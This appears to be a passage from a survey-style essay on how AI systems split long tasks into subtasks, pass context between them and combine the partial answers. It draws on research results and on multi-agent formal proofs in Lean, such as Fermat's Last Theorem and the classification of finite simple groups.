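The model that writes the subtasks may not need to be as strong as the one that solves them. Liu and colleagues tried three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in each role on competition mathematics. Using a larger model to solve the subtasks raised accuracy much more than using a larger model to plan them, although the smaller models often wrote plans that did not follow the required format. Zhang and colleagues instead put the stronger model at the top, but in their system the top model writes the code and combines the answers as well as planning.

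### Models trained to call themselves

Most of the models in these experiments had no training in recursion and worked from written instructions. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 1,000 records of Qwen3-Coder's runs. They focused the training on the top of the tree, reasoning that the model could already answer the ordinary questions in the calls at the bottom. The model's scores on the four tests rose by a median of 28%, even though the training tasks were unrelated to the tests.

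In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) trained models on a simpler form of recursion, with no programming environment. The model can call itself to solve a subtask in a fresh context, a new text that contains none of the earlier work. Only the answer goes back to the parent.

One of their tasks was the kind of yes-or-no puzzle described above, in which the choices must satisfy a list of conditions. The model fixes one choice and calls itself on what remains. If that fails, it tries the opposite choice. It stops splitting when the choices so far satisfy every condition or contradict one. A small model trained this way correctly judged whether a puzzle had a solution on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, although its training had included no hard puzzles. Random guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o scored 70%, 55% and 49%, but it had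 no special training on these puzzles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion.

Their second experiment is a fairer comparison. They trained identical small models to search for a forced win in Go on a four-by-four board. The model that called itself reproduced the entire search correctly for 91.8% of positions, while the one that wrote the search out as a single text did so for 73.4%. When the searches were longer than any in training, the figures were 38.5% and 1.0%.

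They also prove that depth matters in principle. Suppose a model can see S tokens at once, at least enough to hold the problem. If its recursive calls can nest only to a fixed depth, it can solve no more than it could by repeatedly summarising its own notes. With unlimited depth, it can solve any problem that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows exponentially with S. The proof splits a computation into its individual steps, so it assumes that a program for the problem already exists. The depth may also have to grow exponentially, and the model may solve the same subtask many times unless the system stores its answers. The result concerns how much a model must see at once, and does not show that a person could judge the pieces.

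A follow-up paper suggests why recursion helped with longer searches. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on nested arithmetic problems such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. The steps here give 4, then 6 (from 16), then 7. One model was given all the working so far, and the other was given only the current subproblem. Both were almost perfect on problems no longer than those in training. When the working was 1.25 to 1.5 times as long, the model given only the subproblem was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the other.

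The model that saw everything had learned shortcuts. In one test, a result from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer in the training problems. On new problems without this coincidence, the model still gave the inner result 92.7% of the time and was right only 7% of the time. The model that could not see the inner result was right 87.3% of the time. These are toy problems with exact rules, and each subproblem contains everything needed to solve it, which is often not true of a passage from a novel.

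### When to stop splitting

A model that decides for itself when to stop can stop too late or too early. Without a warning in its instructions, Qwen3-Coder tried to delegate everything and made thousands of calls for basic tasks. Zhang and colleagues also saw models stop too early and submit their plan as the final answer.

Liu and colleagues measured how splitting an already easy task affects accuracy and token use. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, GPT-4o mini scored 33.1% when it had to answer immediately. When it reasoned step by step in a single call, it scored 93.2% and used 396 tokens per problem. In plan-and-execute, the model first writes a list of subtasks and then solves each in a separate call. This method scored 92.3% and took five calls and 2,443 tokens per problem, about six times as many tokens. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and newer models can do more in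 a single call, so splitting problems like these is probably even less useful for them.

Splitting justified the extra tokens on a harder task, writing a story that includes the answers to five trivia questions. Step-by-step reasoning scored 49.8% with 591 tokens, while a form of plan-and-execute whose plan states which subtasks depend on which others scored 64.6% with 3,432 tokens.

Liu and colleagues have the model choose a method before it starts, to get the benefit of splitting without always using the extra tokens. It can answer directly, reason step by step, or use one of several ways of splitting the task. After answering, the model rates its confidence from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system tries again, starting with the simplest method and moving on to more elaborate ones if necessary. On GSM8K this scored 93.6% with 517 tokens. On the programming problems it scored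 88.6% with 846 tokens, compared with 90.1% and 3,422 tokens for writing one subtask at a time.

The confidence rating is the weak point. When the story had to include ten trivia answers, the system scored 55.7%, compared with 64.1% for the plan with stated dependencies. The system averaged only 1.57 calls per story, so it rarely split the task. The model apparently gave high confidence ratings to first attempts that left out many of the answers.

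## Solving the pieces without shared context, and in parallel

Even a short piece of a task can be impossible to solve well from the information the worker is given. This happened with the dance request in *Pride and Prejudice*. Splitting the passage further would not have helped, because the missing information was elsewhere in the chapter.

### Self-contained and parallel subtasks

Independence requires subtasks to be both self-contained and parallel, but either property can hold without the other:

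| | Can start at once | Has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | Picking the third letter of each word in one part of a list | Finding where 20 more repetitions take an item, after the first 20 have taken it to place 37 |
| Not self-contained | Summarising a passage with no knowledge of the rest of the novel | Summarising a passage with the help of earlier summaries, when only a later chapter explains it |

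The question about repetitions can't be asked until the first answer is known, but it then contains everything a worker needs. Two hundred workers could summarise all the passages of a novel in the same ten minutes, but some of the summaries would be wrong because a passage doesn't always contain the context needed to understand it.

The test for self-containment also gives a measure of what is lost, provided the two workers are equally skilled:

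loss = score with everything − score with the stated input only

If workers who know the whole chapter summarise 90 passages out of 100 correctly, and workers who see only the passages manage 80, the missing context lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points.

With models the loss can come out negative, because a long text may confuse them more than it informs them, as happened with Llama's book summaries. Xu and colleagues separate the two effects by imagining perfect workers:

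ρ = best score obtainable from perfect answers to the pieces / score of the correct whole answer

The perfect answers must still fit the form and length that the split allows. If ρ is far below 1, better models will not solve the problem, but a different split might. Nobody has perfect workers, so Xu and colleagues estimated the effect of dependence from how the results changed with piece size. Dependence was the main source of error in only one of their six tasks, naming a speaker from clues scattered through a script.

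According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), missing information matters when two situations look the same to the worker but call for different answers. Suppose the same passage appeared in two novels, and the man wanted a dance in one and a marriage in the other. A worker who saw only the passage would have to write the same summary for both, and one would be wrong. If the novels differed only in what the man had eaten for breakfast, the worker would not need to know.

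### Older versions of the criterion

Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, described a similar property of systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are much stronger than the links between them. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach about the same temperature within hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out. To predict one room's temperature over the next hour, you can ignore the other rooms. To predict it over several days, you also need their average temperatures, but not those of individual cubicles.

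Passing short summaries forward through a novel also relies on each part needing only a rough account of the rest. This works for a character's death, which fits in a sentence, but works badly for a resentment that builds up through small details.

The computer scientist David Parnas turned the idea into a rule for designers in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He split a small indexing program into modules in two ways. The first followed the order of the work, with separate modules to read the lines of text, rearrange their words, sort the results and print them. All of these modules relied on how the program stored the lines in memory, so changing the storage would have meant rewriting every one. In the second, one module handled the storage and the others got words from it through a fixed set of commands, so only the storage module would have to change.

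Parnas's rule, now known as information hiding, is to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and confine each to one module. For a subtask, this means a small interface, which consists of what the subtask receives and the form of the answer it must return. Splitting a job into its successive steps, often the most obvious choice, can leave every worker dependent on the same details.

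### Why a supervisor wants both properties

A self-contained subtask takes less time to judge. In the book experiment, a leaf passage was about 600 tokens long, and GPT-3 had room for roughly another 1,300 tokens of earlier summaries. A judge who checks a summary against both reads about three times as much as one who needs only the passage.

Mistakes are also easier to trace when workers don't share context. A wrong answer is the worker's fault if the stated input was complete, and the subtask writer's fault if it wasn't. But if a worker has read ten earlier summaries and gets a character's name wrong, the error could have started in any of them.

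Parallel subtasks save time, but a few links between them can cancel most of the saving. A tree for a typical novel might have 200 leaves, 20 tasks at height 1, 3 at height 2 and the final summary. If every task takes one round and there are enough workers for all of them, a tree with no links between siblings takes four rounds, one for each level from the leaves to the final summary.

Now suppose each summary has to wait for the one before it at its level, as in the book experiment. The last leaf finishes in round 200, the last task at height 1 in round 201, the last at height 2 in round 202 and the final summary in round 203. One worker would need 224 rounds to do all 224 tasks, so an unlimited number of workers saves less than a tenth of the time.

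Most of the delay comes from the long chain of leaves. If each leaf waited only for earlier leaves with the same parent, with ten leaves per parent and no other links, the tree would take 13 rounds. Another option is to summarise every passage twice, first alone and then with its neighbours' first drafts. That takes 5 rounds and 200 extra calls, but the drafts may contain the mistakes that the context was meant to prevent.

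### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to let neighbouring pieces overlap. Xu and colleagues tried this with Llama on texts of 128,000 tokens, with neighbouring pieces sharing 1,000 tokens. The results were mixed, and any gains were mostly marginal. An overlap helps only when the missing information is just across the boundary. A 1,000-token overlap also increases the total amount of reading by about 14% when pieces are 8,000 tokens long, and doubles it when they are 2,000.

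A shared brief gives every worker the same background, such as a list of characters and their other names. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested briefs on jobs such as writing a mathematics reference book. Before workers start in parallel, a planning agent writes down the notation, names and formats they must all use. Each worker also starts with a copy of the planner's whole conversation, so it doesn't have to work out the same things again. Across four jobs, the full system delivered an average of 42.9 words per second, compared with 32.6 without the brief and 30.9 without the copied conversation.

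These figures measure speed, not accuracy. Copying the conversation to workers gives them the context they lack, but it makes oversight laborious, since a judge may have to read the conversation to see why a worker did something. A brief can be much shorter, but a mistake in it reaches every worker, so their errors are no longer independent.

Passing earlier answers forward makes a later subtask more self-contained, but the workers have to take turns. It can still be worthwhile. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare one agent that does a long job alone with a series of agents that leave notes for each other. The single agent makes more mistakes as its text grows. A fresh agent starts with a short text, but the note may have left something out. In the simplest version of their model, handing over after every step is better once the number of steps exceeds

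2(h + λs) / (λk)

Here h is the loss at each handover, λ is the rise in the failure rate per token of text, s is the length of a note and k is the number of tokens each step adds. With Anchan and Sen's illustrative values (h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, s = 300 and k = 400), this comes to 21.5, so handing over is worthwhile from 22 steps.

Anchan and Sen tested the model on keeping a running balance for a ledger. The agents used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and handed over every five transactions. Some entries cancel an earlier deposit and identify it only by number, so if the handover note omits the amount, the next balance is wrong. From separate measurements of the two kinds of loss, they predicted that splitting the work would do better than not splitting it from about 10 transactions. It did better at 20, 50 and 100, but they tested nothing shorter, so the experiment does not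 show where the advantage begins. The handover loss can be close to zero if the notes contain the complete state of the work, which is how Meyerson and colleagues completed a puzzle of a million steps.

Workers could also request missing information. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala et al., 2025) gives an example of what can happen when the system doesn't support this. A model had to replace five names with their lengths and reverse the resulting list. It split the task in two but left the names out of the first subtask. The worker returned "Could you provide the list of words?" The system treated this question as the answer and passed it to the second worker as the list to reverse. The aggregator, which had access to the original task, identified the problem and solved the whole task itself.

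A reply to the first worker would have prevented this. But each question adds at least one round of waiting, and someone who knows the wider task has to answer it. If every leaf worker on a novel asked one question, that person would have 200 to answer.

### A dependency graph in place of a tree

The same system, RDD for short, lets the model mark which subtasks need which answers. The model gives each subtask a label, and when one subtask needs another's answer, the model can put the other's label in its text. A scheduler waits for the answer, inserts it and sends the completed text to a worker. The subtasks and their links form a directed acyclic graph, a network whose links run one way and never form a loop.

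For example, the task might be to replace Lucy, Abdou and Olivier with the lengths of their names plus one, reverse the list and give the first two items. The model writes two subtasks:

- P-1: replace each name with its length plus one.
- P-2: reverse the list {P-1}.

It then splits P-1 into three questions about the length of a name and a fourth subtask that adds one to each answer. The three questions can run in parallel and return 4, 5 and 7, but the fourth subtask has to wait for them. P-1 then returns 5, 6 and 8. P-2 returns 8, 6 and 5, and the final answer is 8, 6. Counting only the answers, the seven tasks take five rounds, the length of the longest chain. A tree that cannot pass answers between siblings could not express P-2, because P-2's input does not exist when the model writes that subtask.

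Workers can't see the original task or the other subtasks, so the instructions require the model to include all necessary data in each subtask. The model sometimes fails to do this, as the example with the missing names shows.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested RDD with Llama 3 70B on two tasks, using 100 problems of each size. The comparison method reasoned step by step many times and picked the most consistent answer, so that both methods used similar amounts of computation. In the first task, the model had to take the letter at a given position from each word in a list and join the letters, so each word could be handled independently. With worked examples from unrelated tasks, RDD overtook the comparison method between 10 and 20 words, but its accuracy still fell from 93% with 5 words to 42% with 50 and 11% with 90.

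The second task was to replace words with their lengths and reverse the list, which has a natural dependency. RDD overtook the comparison method between 5 and 7 words. With 20 words, RDD took 3.0 hours for the 100 problems and the comparison method took 6.3. However, the comparison method repeated its step-by-step reasoning, and a single round would have taken less time. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues did not measure how much time running subtasks in parallel would save. They also did not run the second task without the dependency links, so the result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the links contributed.

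### Teams of agents on parallel and sequential tasks

The largest comparison of dependent and independent work comes from experiments on teams of AI agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave teams and single agents the same total number of turns. These are the average scores on three of the sets, in per cent:

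| | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| Agents working separately | about 55 | 17.0 | 44.4 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 63.1 | 28.2 | 50.6 |
| Agents that exchange messages | 60.9 | 33.2 | 49.4 |
| Coordinator and messages | 60.4 | 34.6 | 51.1 |

Records of the runs suggest why the results for finance and planning differed so much. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to make an object from materials it already has. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials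 and a third to do the crafting, although only the third was necessary.

Dependence may not explain the whole difference. The planning tasks also had the higher single-agent score, and Kim and colleagues found that teams generally stop helping once one agent alone scores above about 45%. Team members also shared a fixed number of turns, so each had fewer turns to finish a chain of steps. Kim and colleagues gave each set of tasks a complexity score, intended to reflect both difficulty and how much later steps depend on earlier ones. Finance scored 0.41 and planning 0.42, so the score did not predict the difference. The explanation that finance tasks split naturally and planning tasks don't is plausible, but it comes from looking at the runs afterwards.

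Many real tasks combine independent parts with steps that must be done in order. Anchan and Sen discuss a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which several investors' transactions are buried in long tables of prices. The investors are independent of each other, but each investor's transactions have to be worked through in order. An expert assigned separate agents to each investor, which kept each chain of transactions together. GPT-5 scored 96.5 with this split, compared with 57.0 when it answered several times and chose the most consistent answer. Six systems that organised their own teams gained at most 6.6 points on this task. The expert's split raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because GPT-4o could not do the individual steps reliably.

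Lin and colleagues use a rule to decide when to run subtasks in parallel. The planner predicts how many tokens each answer will need and how long the shared brief will be. The system then calculates

total length of all the answers / (length of the longest answer + length of the brief)

and runs the subtasks in parallel if the result is above 1.9. Six chapters of 4,000 tokens with a brief of 1,000 give 24,000 / 5,000 = 4.8, so they run in parallel. The rule uses tokens because the model is poor at predicting time. The correlation between its predictions and the outcome was 0.77 for tokens and 0.16 for time.

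In the mathematics reference book, the six chapters could run in parallel, but the four appendices were full of cross-references. The system produced 34 to 41 words per second when it wrote the appendices in parallel and 45 to 51 when it wrote them one after another. The threshold of 1.9 is exactly the point where this job switches from one method to the other, so the job is not an independent test of the rule. Across all nine jobs, SquidAgent averaged 38.1 words per second and a single agent 17.2. Two systems that always run subtasks in parallel once their stated dependencies are met reached 13.4 and 15.9.

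The best choice also depends on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports experiments on writing programs along with proofs that they are correct. Splitting the work into subgoals was clearly better than working in sequence for Gemini 3, but worse for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even when a task suits a team, extra workers bring smaller gains after a point. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes teams of different sizes building web applications. Tokens used per agent fell until teams had about eight agents, then rose as coordinating the agents used more tokens than dividing the work saved.

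## Combining partial answers into a whole answer

The agent that booked several restaurant tables for one group had correct code for every piece and failed only when it combined the pieces. An aggregator can avoid this risk completely for some questions about lists and numbers, and these simple cases show what it needs from the workers.

### Answers that combine exactly

Take two lists, x and y, and write xy for the list you get by putting y after x. A question f is exactly composable if there is an operation ⊕ such that, for every x and y,

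f(xy) = f(x) ⊕ f(y)

The aggregator can then work out the answer for the joined list from the two separate answers, without seeing either list. The grouping of the pieces doesn't matter. With three pieces, the aggregator can combine the first two answers and then combine the result with the third, or start with the last two. Both routes lead to f(xyz), so a tree of any shape gives the same result. The order of the pieces may still matter. To answer "What is the first word?", for example, the aggregator keeps the answer from the earlier piece.

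You can show that a question lacks this property by finding two lists that have the same answer but have different answers once you add the same items to both. No operation can then combine the partial answers correctly, because the aggregator would receive identical reports in both cases.

A sum passes this test. A worker who reports a sum of 8 may have been given 3 and 5 or just 8, but combining it with a list that sums to 10 gives 18 either way.

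The mean of a whole list can't be computed from the means of its parts alone. The lists [2, 4] and [3] both have a mean of 3, but appending 9 to each gives means of 5 and 6. If each worker returns a sum and a count instead, the aggregator can add these up and divide once at the end. For [2, 4] and [9], the workers return (6, 2) and (9, 1), which add up to (15, 3) and give a mean of 5.

Finding the second-smallest number needs a different fix. Suppose one worker has 1, 8 and 9 and another has 3, 5 and 7. Their second-smallest numbers are 8 and 5, but the second-smallest of all six is 3, which appears in neither answer. If each worker returns its two smallest numbers, the aggregator gets 1, 8, 3 and 5 and can pick out the 3. To find the tenth-smallest number, each worker has to return its ten smallest.

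No similar short fix works for the exact median, the middle number of a sorted list. Suppose one worker has 4, 7 and 20, and another has two numbers. If those two are very small, the median of all five is 4. If they are very large, it is 20, and if there is one of each, it is 7. The first worker doesn't have the other two numbers, so its answer has to let the aggregator recover all three of its own.

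The same argument works for a piece of any length. Adding n − k very small numbers and k − 1 very large ones to a piece with n different numbers makes the median the k-th smallest of the original n. A worker with a million numbers would therefore have to pass on all of them, so no message of a short, fixed size is enough.

There are two ways around this. If the numbers can take only a few values, such as ages from 0 to 120, each worker can return how many times each value occurs, which is 121 counts however long the list is. Otherwise the aggregator can search for the median in rounds. In each round it names a value, each worker returns how many of its numbers are no larger, and the aggregator uses the total to halve the range that contains the median. For whole numbers from 1 to a million this takes 20 rounds. The messages are short, but the rounds can't run in parallel because each depends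 on the result of the one before.

### What each piece should return

In each remedy, the workers answer a different question from the parent's. If the parent question asks for a mean, for example, the workers return sums and counts. The workers have to return what is needed to answer the parent question, and copying that question into every subtask often fails to produce it.

Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether an AI agent spent more than $500 in ten days, and gives each day's records to a different worker with the same question. If the agent spent $100 a day, all ten workers correctly answer no, although it spent $1,000 in total. The workers should have returned amounts. Yes-or-no answers do combine correctly when a single piece can settle the question, such as whether the agent made any single payment over $500.

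Any question can be answered exactly from the workers' outputs if every worker returns its whole input, but then the aggregator has to do all the work. Good outputs therefore have to be short as well as sufficient to answer the whole question.

Precise interfaces also seem to suit current AI agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs. They do less well as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

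### When answers combine only approximately

Summaries are not exactly composable, because the result depends on how the text is grouped. OpenAI's book summaries changed a good deal when the team moved the boundaries between passages. Regrouping the pieces can also reveal errors on questions with one correct answer, even if nobody knows that answer. If two groupings give different results, at least one result is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both results may contain the same mistake.

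For such cases, Xu and colleagues measure how much of a perfect score remains after each stage of the work. They use three ratios:

- Task fidelity is the ratio ρ from their experiment with imaginary perfect workers, the share of a perfect score that the split itself leaves within reach.
- Aggregator fidelity compares the actual aggregator with an ideal one when both receive perfect partial answers.
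- Model fidelity compares the actual aggregator's score when it receives the workers' real answers with its score when it receives perfect ones.

Here is an invented example in which the correct whole answer scores 100:

| Partial answers | Aggregator | Score | Ratio to the previous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Ideal | 95 | 0.95 (task) |
| Perfect | Actual | 85.5 | 0.90 (aggregator) |
| Actual | Actual | 68.4 | 0.80 (model) |

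The share of the score that the system keeps is the product of the three:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

Taking −ln of each ratio turns the product into a sum of losses:

0.0513 + 0.1054 + 0.2231 = 0.3798

The workers' errors account for 59% of the total loss, so better workers would help most. But even perfect workers and a perfect aggregator could not score above 95 with this split.

The product is true by arithmetic because the intermediate scores cancel out. It sorts losses into three kinds but predicts nothing by itself. The ratios also affect one another. Improving the aggregator can also raise model fidelity, because a better aggregator may detect the workers' mistakes. Llama did this when it detected that the names were missing from a subtask and solved the whole task itself.

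### When splitting beats one strong model

Xu and colleagues also prove that, under two assumptions, a split system does better than a single strong model once the text is long enough. The first is that the single model's loss per token increases without limit as the text gets longer. The second is that the split system uses pieces of a fixed size and loses at most a fixed amount per piece, including any loss from combining them. The split system's total loss then grows at most in proportion to the text's length, so beyond some length the single model's loss is larger.

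Suppose that for a text of T thousand tokens, the single model's loss is T²/10,000 and the split system's loss is T/100. The two losses are equal at 100,000 tokens. At 50,000 tokens, the single model keeps 78% of the perfect score and the split system keeps 61%. At 200,000 tokens, the single model keeps 2% and the split system keeps 14%. The split system does better on the longer text, but a supervisor could not rely on either answer. The proof shows which system does better, but not that the better system is good.

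Measurements on single models support the first assumption in some cases. Llama 3.1 correctly looked up a value in a list of 64,000 tokens 91% of the time, but only 15% of the time at 128,000 tokens, so doubling the length multiplied its loss by 20. When GPT-4o had to find a number of a given rank, such as the fifth-largest, its accuracy fell from 54% to 33% over the same range, which multiplied its loss by only 1.8. On a test with four choices, the assumption must fail once the text is long enough, because a model can score about 25% by guessing, which keeps its loss below 1.4 at any length.

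Xu and colleagues distinguish three regimes by where the losses arise:

- In the trivial regime, losses are negligible with or without a split. Their example is finding one item in a text.
- In the "silo effect", the answer depends on links between pieces. Better models can't make up for what the split leaves out.
- In the "brain fog" regime, a single model gets confused by the length of the text. This is where splitting helps most.

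### Results on six tasks

They tested these ideas on six tasks with texts of 128,000 tokens, cut into pieces of between 1,000 and 64,000. The table compares reading the whole text at once with the best result from any piece size:

| Task | Llama, whole text | Llama, split | GPT-4o mini, whole text | GPT-4o mini, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Finding a number by rank | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
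| Open questions | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Summarising | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Naming a hidden speaker | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The scores for open questions and summaries measure overlap with a reference answer, and the others are accuracy.

Splitting helped on every task except naming the speaker. On finding a number, both models did better with splitting than the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 when given the whole list. Llama gained the most on looking up a value, even though that task is meant to belong to the trivial regime, because reading the whole list at once clearly hurts performance there and splitting does not.

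When the task is to find a number by its rank in a list, the workers' answers can be combined exactly if each worker returns enough numbers. The best score was still only 0.57. Combining answers exactly doesn't correct mistakes in them, and the models make mistakes even on short lists. GPT-4o scored 0.67 on lists of 1,000 tokens.

The table somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because it shows the best of seven piece sizes, chosen after the results were known. On multiple-choice questions, Llama scored 0.46 with pieces of 4,000 tokens but only 0.15 with pieces of 1,000, which is worse than the 0.23 it scored with the whole text.

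Xu and colleagues also compared giving each worker the original question with having a planner (Qwen2.5 72B) rewrite the instructions for the workers and the aggregator. For a question about the second-smallest number, the planner told each worker to return its two smallest numbers, which the aggregator needs to be sure of the right answer. The planner's instructions did better on finding numbers and on multiple-choice questions.

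They attribute this gap to the aggregator. But the planner also changed what the workers return, which affects task fidelity by their own definitions. The experiment shows that the interface matters, but not how much of the gain came from combining answers better.

The planner could also write poor interfaces. In one example, the question was how people plan to dress for a graduation, with four answer options. The planner told each worker to report only details relevant to one option, so a worker whose text mostly supported another option would have left that evidence out.

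Letting neighbouring pieces overlap sometimes made results worse. Overlapping 16,000-token pieces by 1,000 tokens lowered Llama's score on open questions from 0.63 to 0.54. Xu and colleagues suggest that overlaps can give the aggregator repeated or conflicting information.

A different approach is to search for relevant passages and give the model only those. This raised Llama's score for looking up a value from 0.15 to as much as 0.81, but lowered its score on open questions from 0.56 to 0.38 at best. Searching works when the question contains the words to look for, but less well when the answer depends on material from all over the text, and the model never sees the passages the search missed.

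### Choosing the size of the pieces

Smaller pieces are easier for the workers, but they cut more links between parts of the document and leave more answers to combine. The best size depends on the task and the model, so Xu and colleagues ran each candidate size on a few randomly chosen documents and kept the one with the highest average score. With seven sizes and five documents, this takes 35 runs.

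Xu and colleagues tried this with three models on two tasks, open questions and summaries, for six cases in all. With ten documents per size, the method matched the best possible score in five cases and came within 0.01 in the other. With five documents, it matched the best score in four cases. With three, it matched the best score in one case and fell 10% to 21% short in the other five. They describe even three documents as enough for a near-optimal choice, which seems too generous.

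The method also needs a score for every final answer. Xu and colleagues had reference answers to compare with, but a supervisor who can't judge the whole answer has no such score. The supervisor would have to choose the size on easier tasks of the same kind and hope it also works for the harder ones.

All these models date from 2024. Newer ones can take in much longer texts, so the length at which splitting starts to help has probably increased.

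### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a program can combine partial answers more reliably than is possible with free text. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check step by step. A long proof in Lean consists of many lemmas, which are smaller theorems that help prove larger ones. The statement of a lemma is its interface, because anyone who uses the lemma needs the statement but not the proof.

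Suppose the goal is to prove that the sum of two primes greater than 2 is always even. One worker proves that every prime greater than 2 is odd. Another proves that the sum of two odd numbers is even. A third proves the goal from these two lemmas. All three can start at once because the third worker knows in advance exactly which lemmas the others will prove.

A badly chosen interface in a proof causes a visible failure. If the first lemma covered all primes, it would be false because 2 is even, so nobody could prove it. If it covered only primes greater than 100, a worker could prove it, but the third worker's proof would fail. When a person combines summaries of a novel, there is no such visible failure if two of them use different names for the same character.

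### How AI agents divided three large proofs

In September 2026, Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude model wrote 13 million lines in 11 days and used 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The work succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform designed to let agents build on each other's results (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). The platform keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement, and the others could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on.

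Prove2Me stores each statement and its proof in separate files so that many agents could work at the same time without editing the same text. It also keeps a plain-language description of each statement, which let agents search for results to reuse. A researcher occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as finishing a theorem of Mazur's.

Two months later, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a second proof of the same theorem, which 1,000 agents produced without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. They gave the team the theorem and 59 milestones to prove, and told a lead agent to split the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database. Each worked on its own copy of the files and submitted finished proofs to a shared version, where a grader checked them.

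The second team took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first, and produced a proof a seventh as long. But it also had more agents, a newer model, the milestones and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run, so the comparison doesn't show that the new way of organising the work was better. The second run does show that agents can divide a very large proof among themselves with general tools, if someone provides the main statements.

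The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups. A group describes the symmetries of something, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the published proof that the list of simple groups is complete, which runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines.

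According to Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), Axiom's engineers and mathematicians first divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Lead agents then split the difficult arguments further, while other agents searched for existing results or wrote Lean code. When an agent needed a result that nobody had proved yet, it asked another agent to prove it. All the results went into one shared collection of code.

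Combining the parts took extra work even with a program to do it. The agents wrote code faster than Lean could recheck everything that depended on it, so Axiom's engineers had to build a new system for storing and reusing earlier checks.

The checking also exposed faults in the published proof. Most were minor, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy ones. The most serious was in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where an agent found a counterexample to a key step. After Axiom consulted two experts who had worked on the original classification, its agents proved the theorem by another route. The new proof established the theorem in the form the classification needed, so the parts that relied on it could use it as planned.

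An earlier project gives some idea of how much of this work can run in parallel. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds part of the same classification directly from the mathematical literature. Its proof of one major theorem contains 30,298 declarations (definitions and results), and the longest chain of dependencies among them has 458 levels, as Han (韩, 2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. If every declaration took the same time and had to wait for those it depends on, unlimited workers could finish about 66 times faster than one.

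The system ran independent tasks in parallel, for a measured gain of 4.2 times, but made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time to keep the parts consistent. It also had to resolve a conflict between the definitions in two classic sources. Each source could be correct by its own definitions, but their results could not be combined until the system settled on common ones.

### What the checker cannot settle

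Lean can establish that a proof is correct for the statement at the top, but that statement may not match what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stated for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

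People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone wrote the theorem only for exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a fairly short proof, because Fermat himself settled that case. Lower in the tree, a lemma that is too weak makes its parent's proof fail, but the top statement has no parent whose proof could expose the error.

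A paper's Lean code sometimes does not cover its main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena points out that in about 38 cases, the code does not state the main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. The company never said that the code covered more, so a reader who sees "checked in Lean" has to look up what Lean checked.

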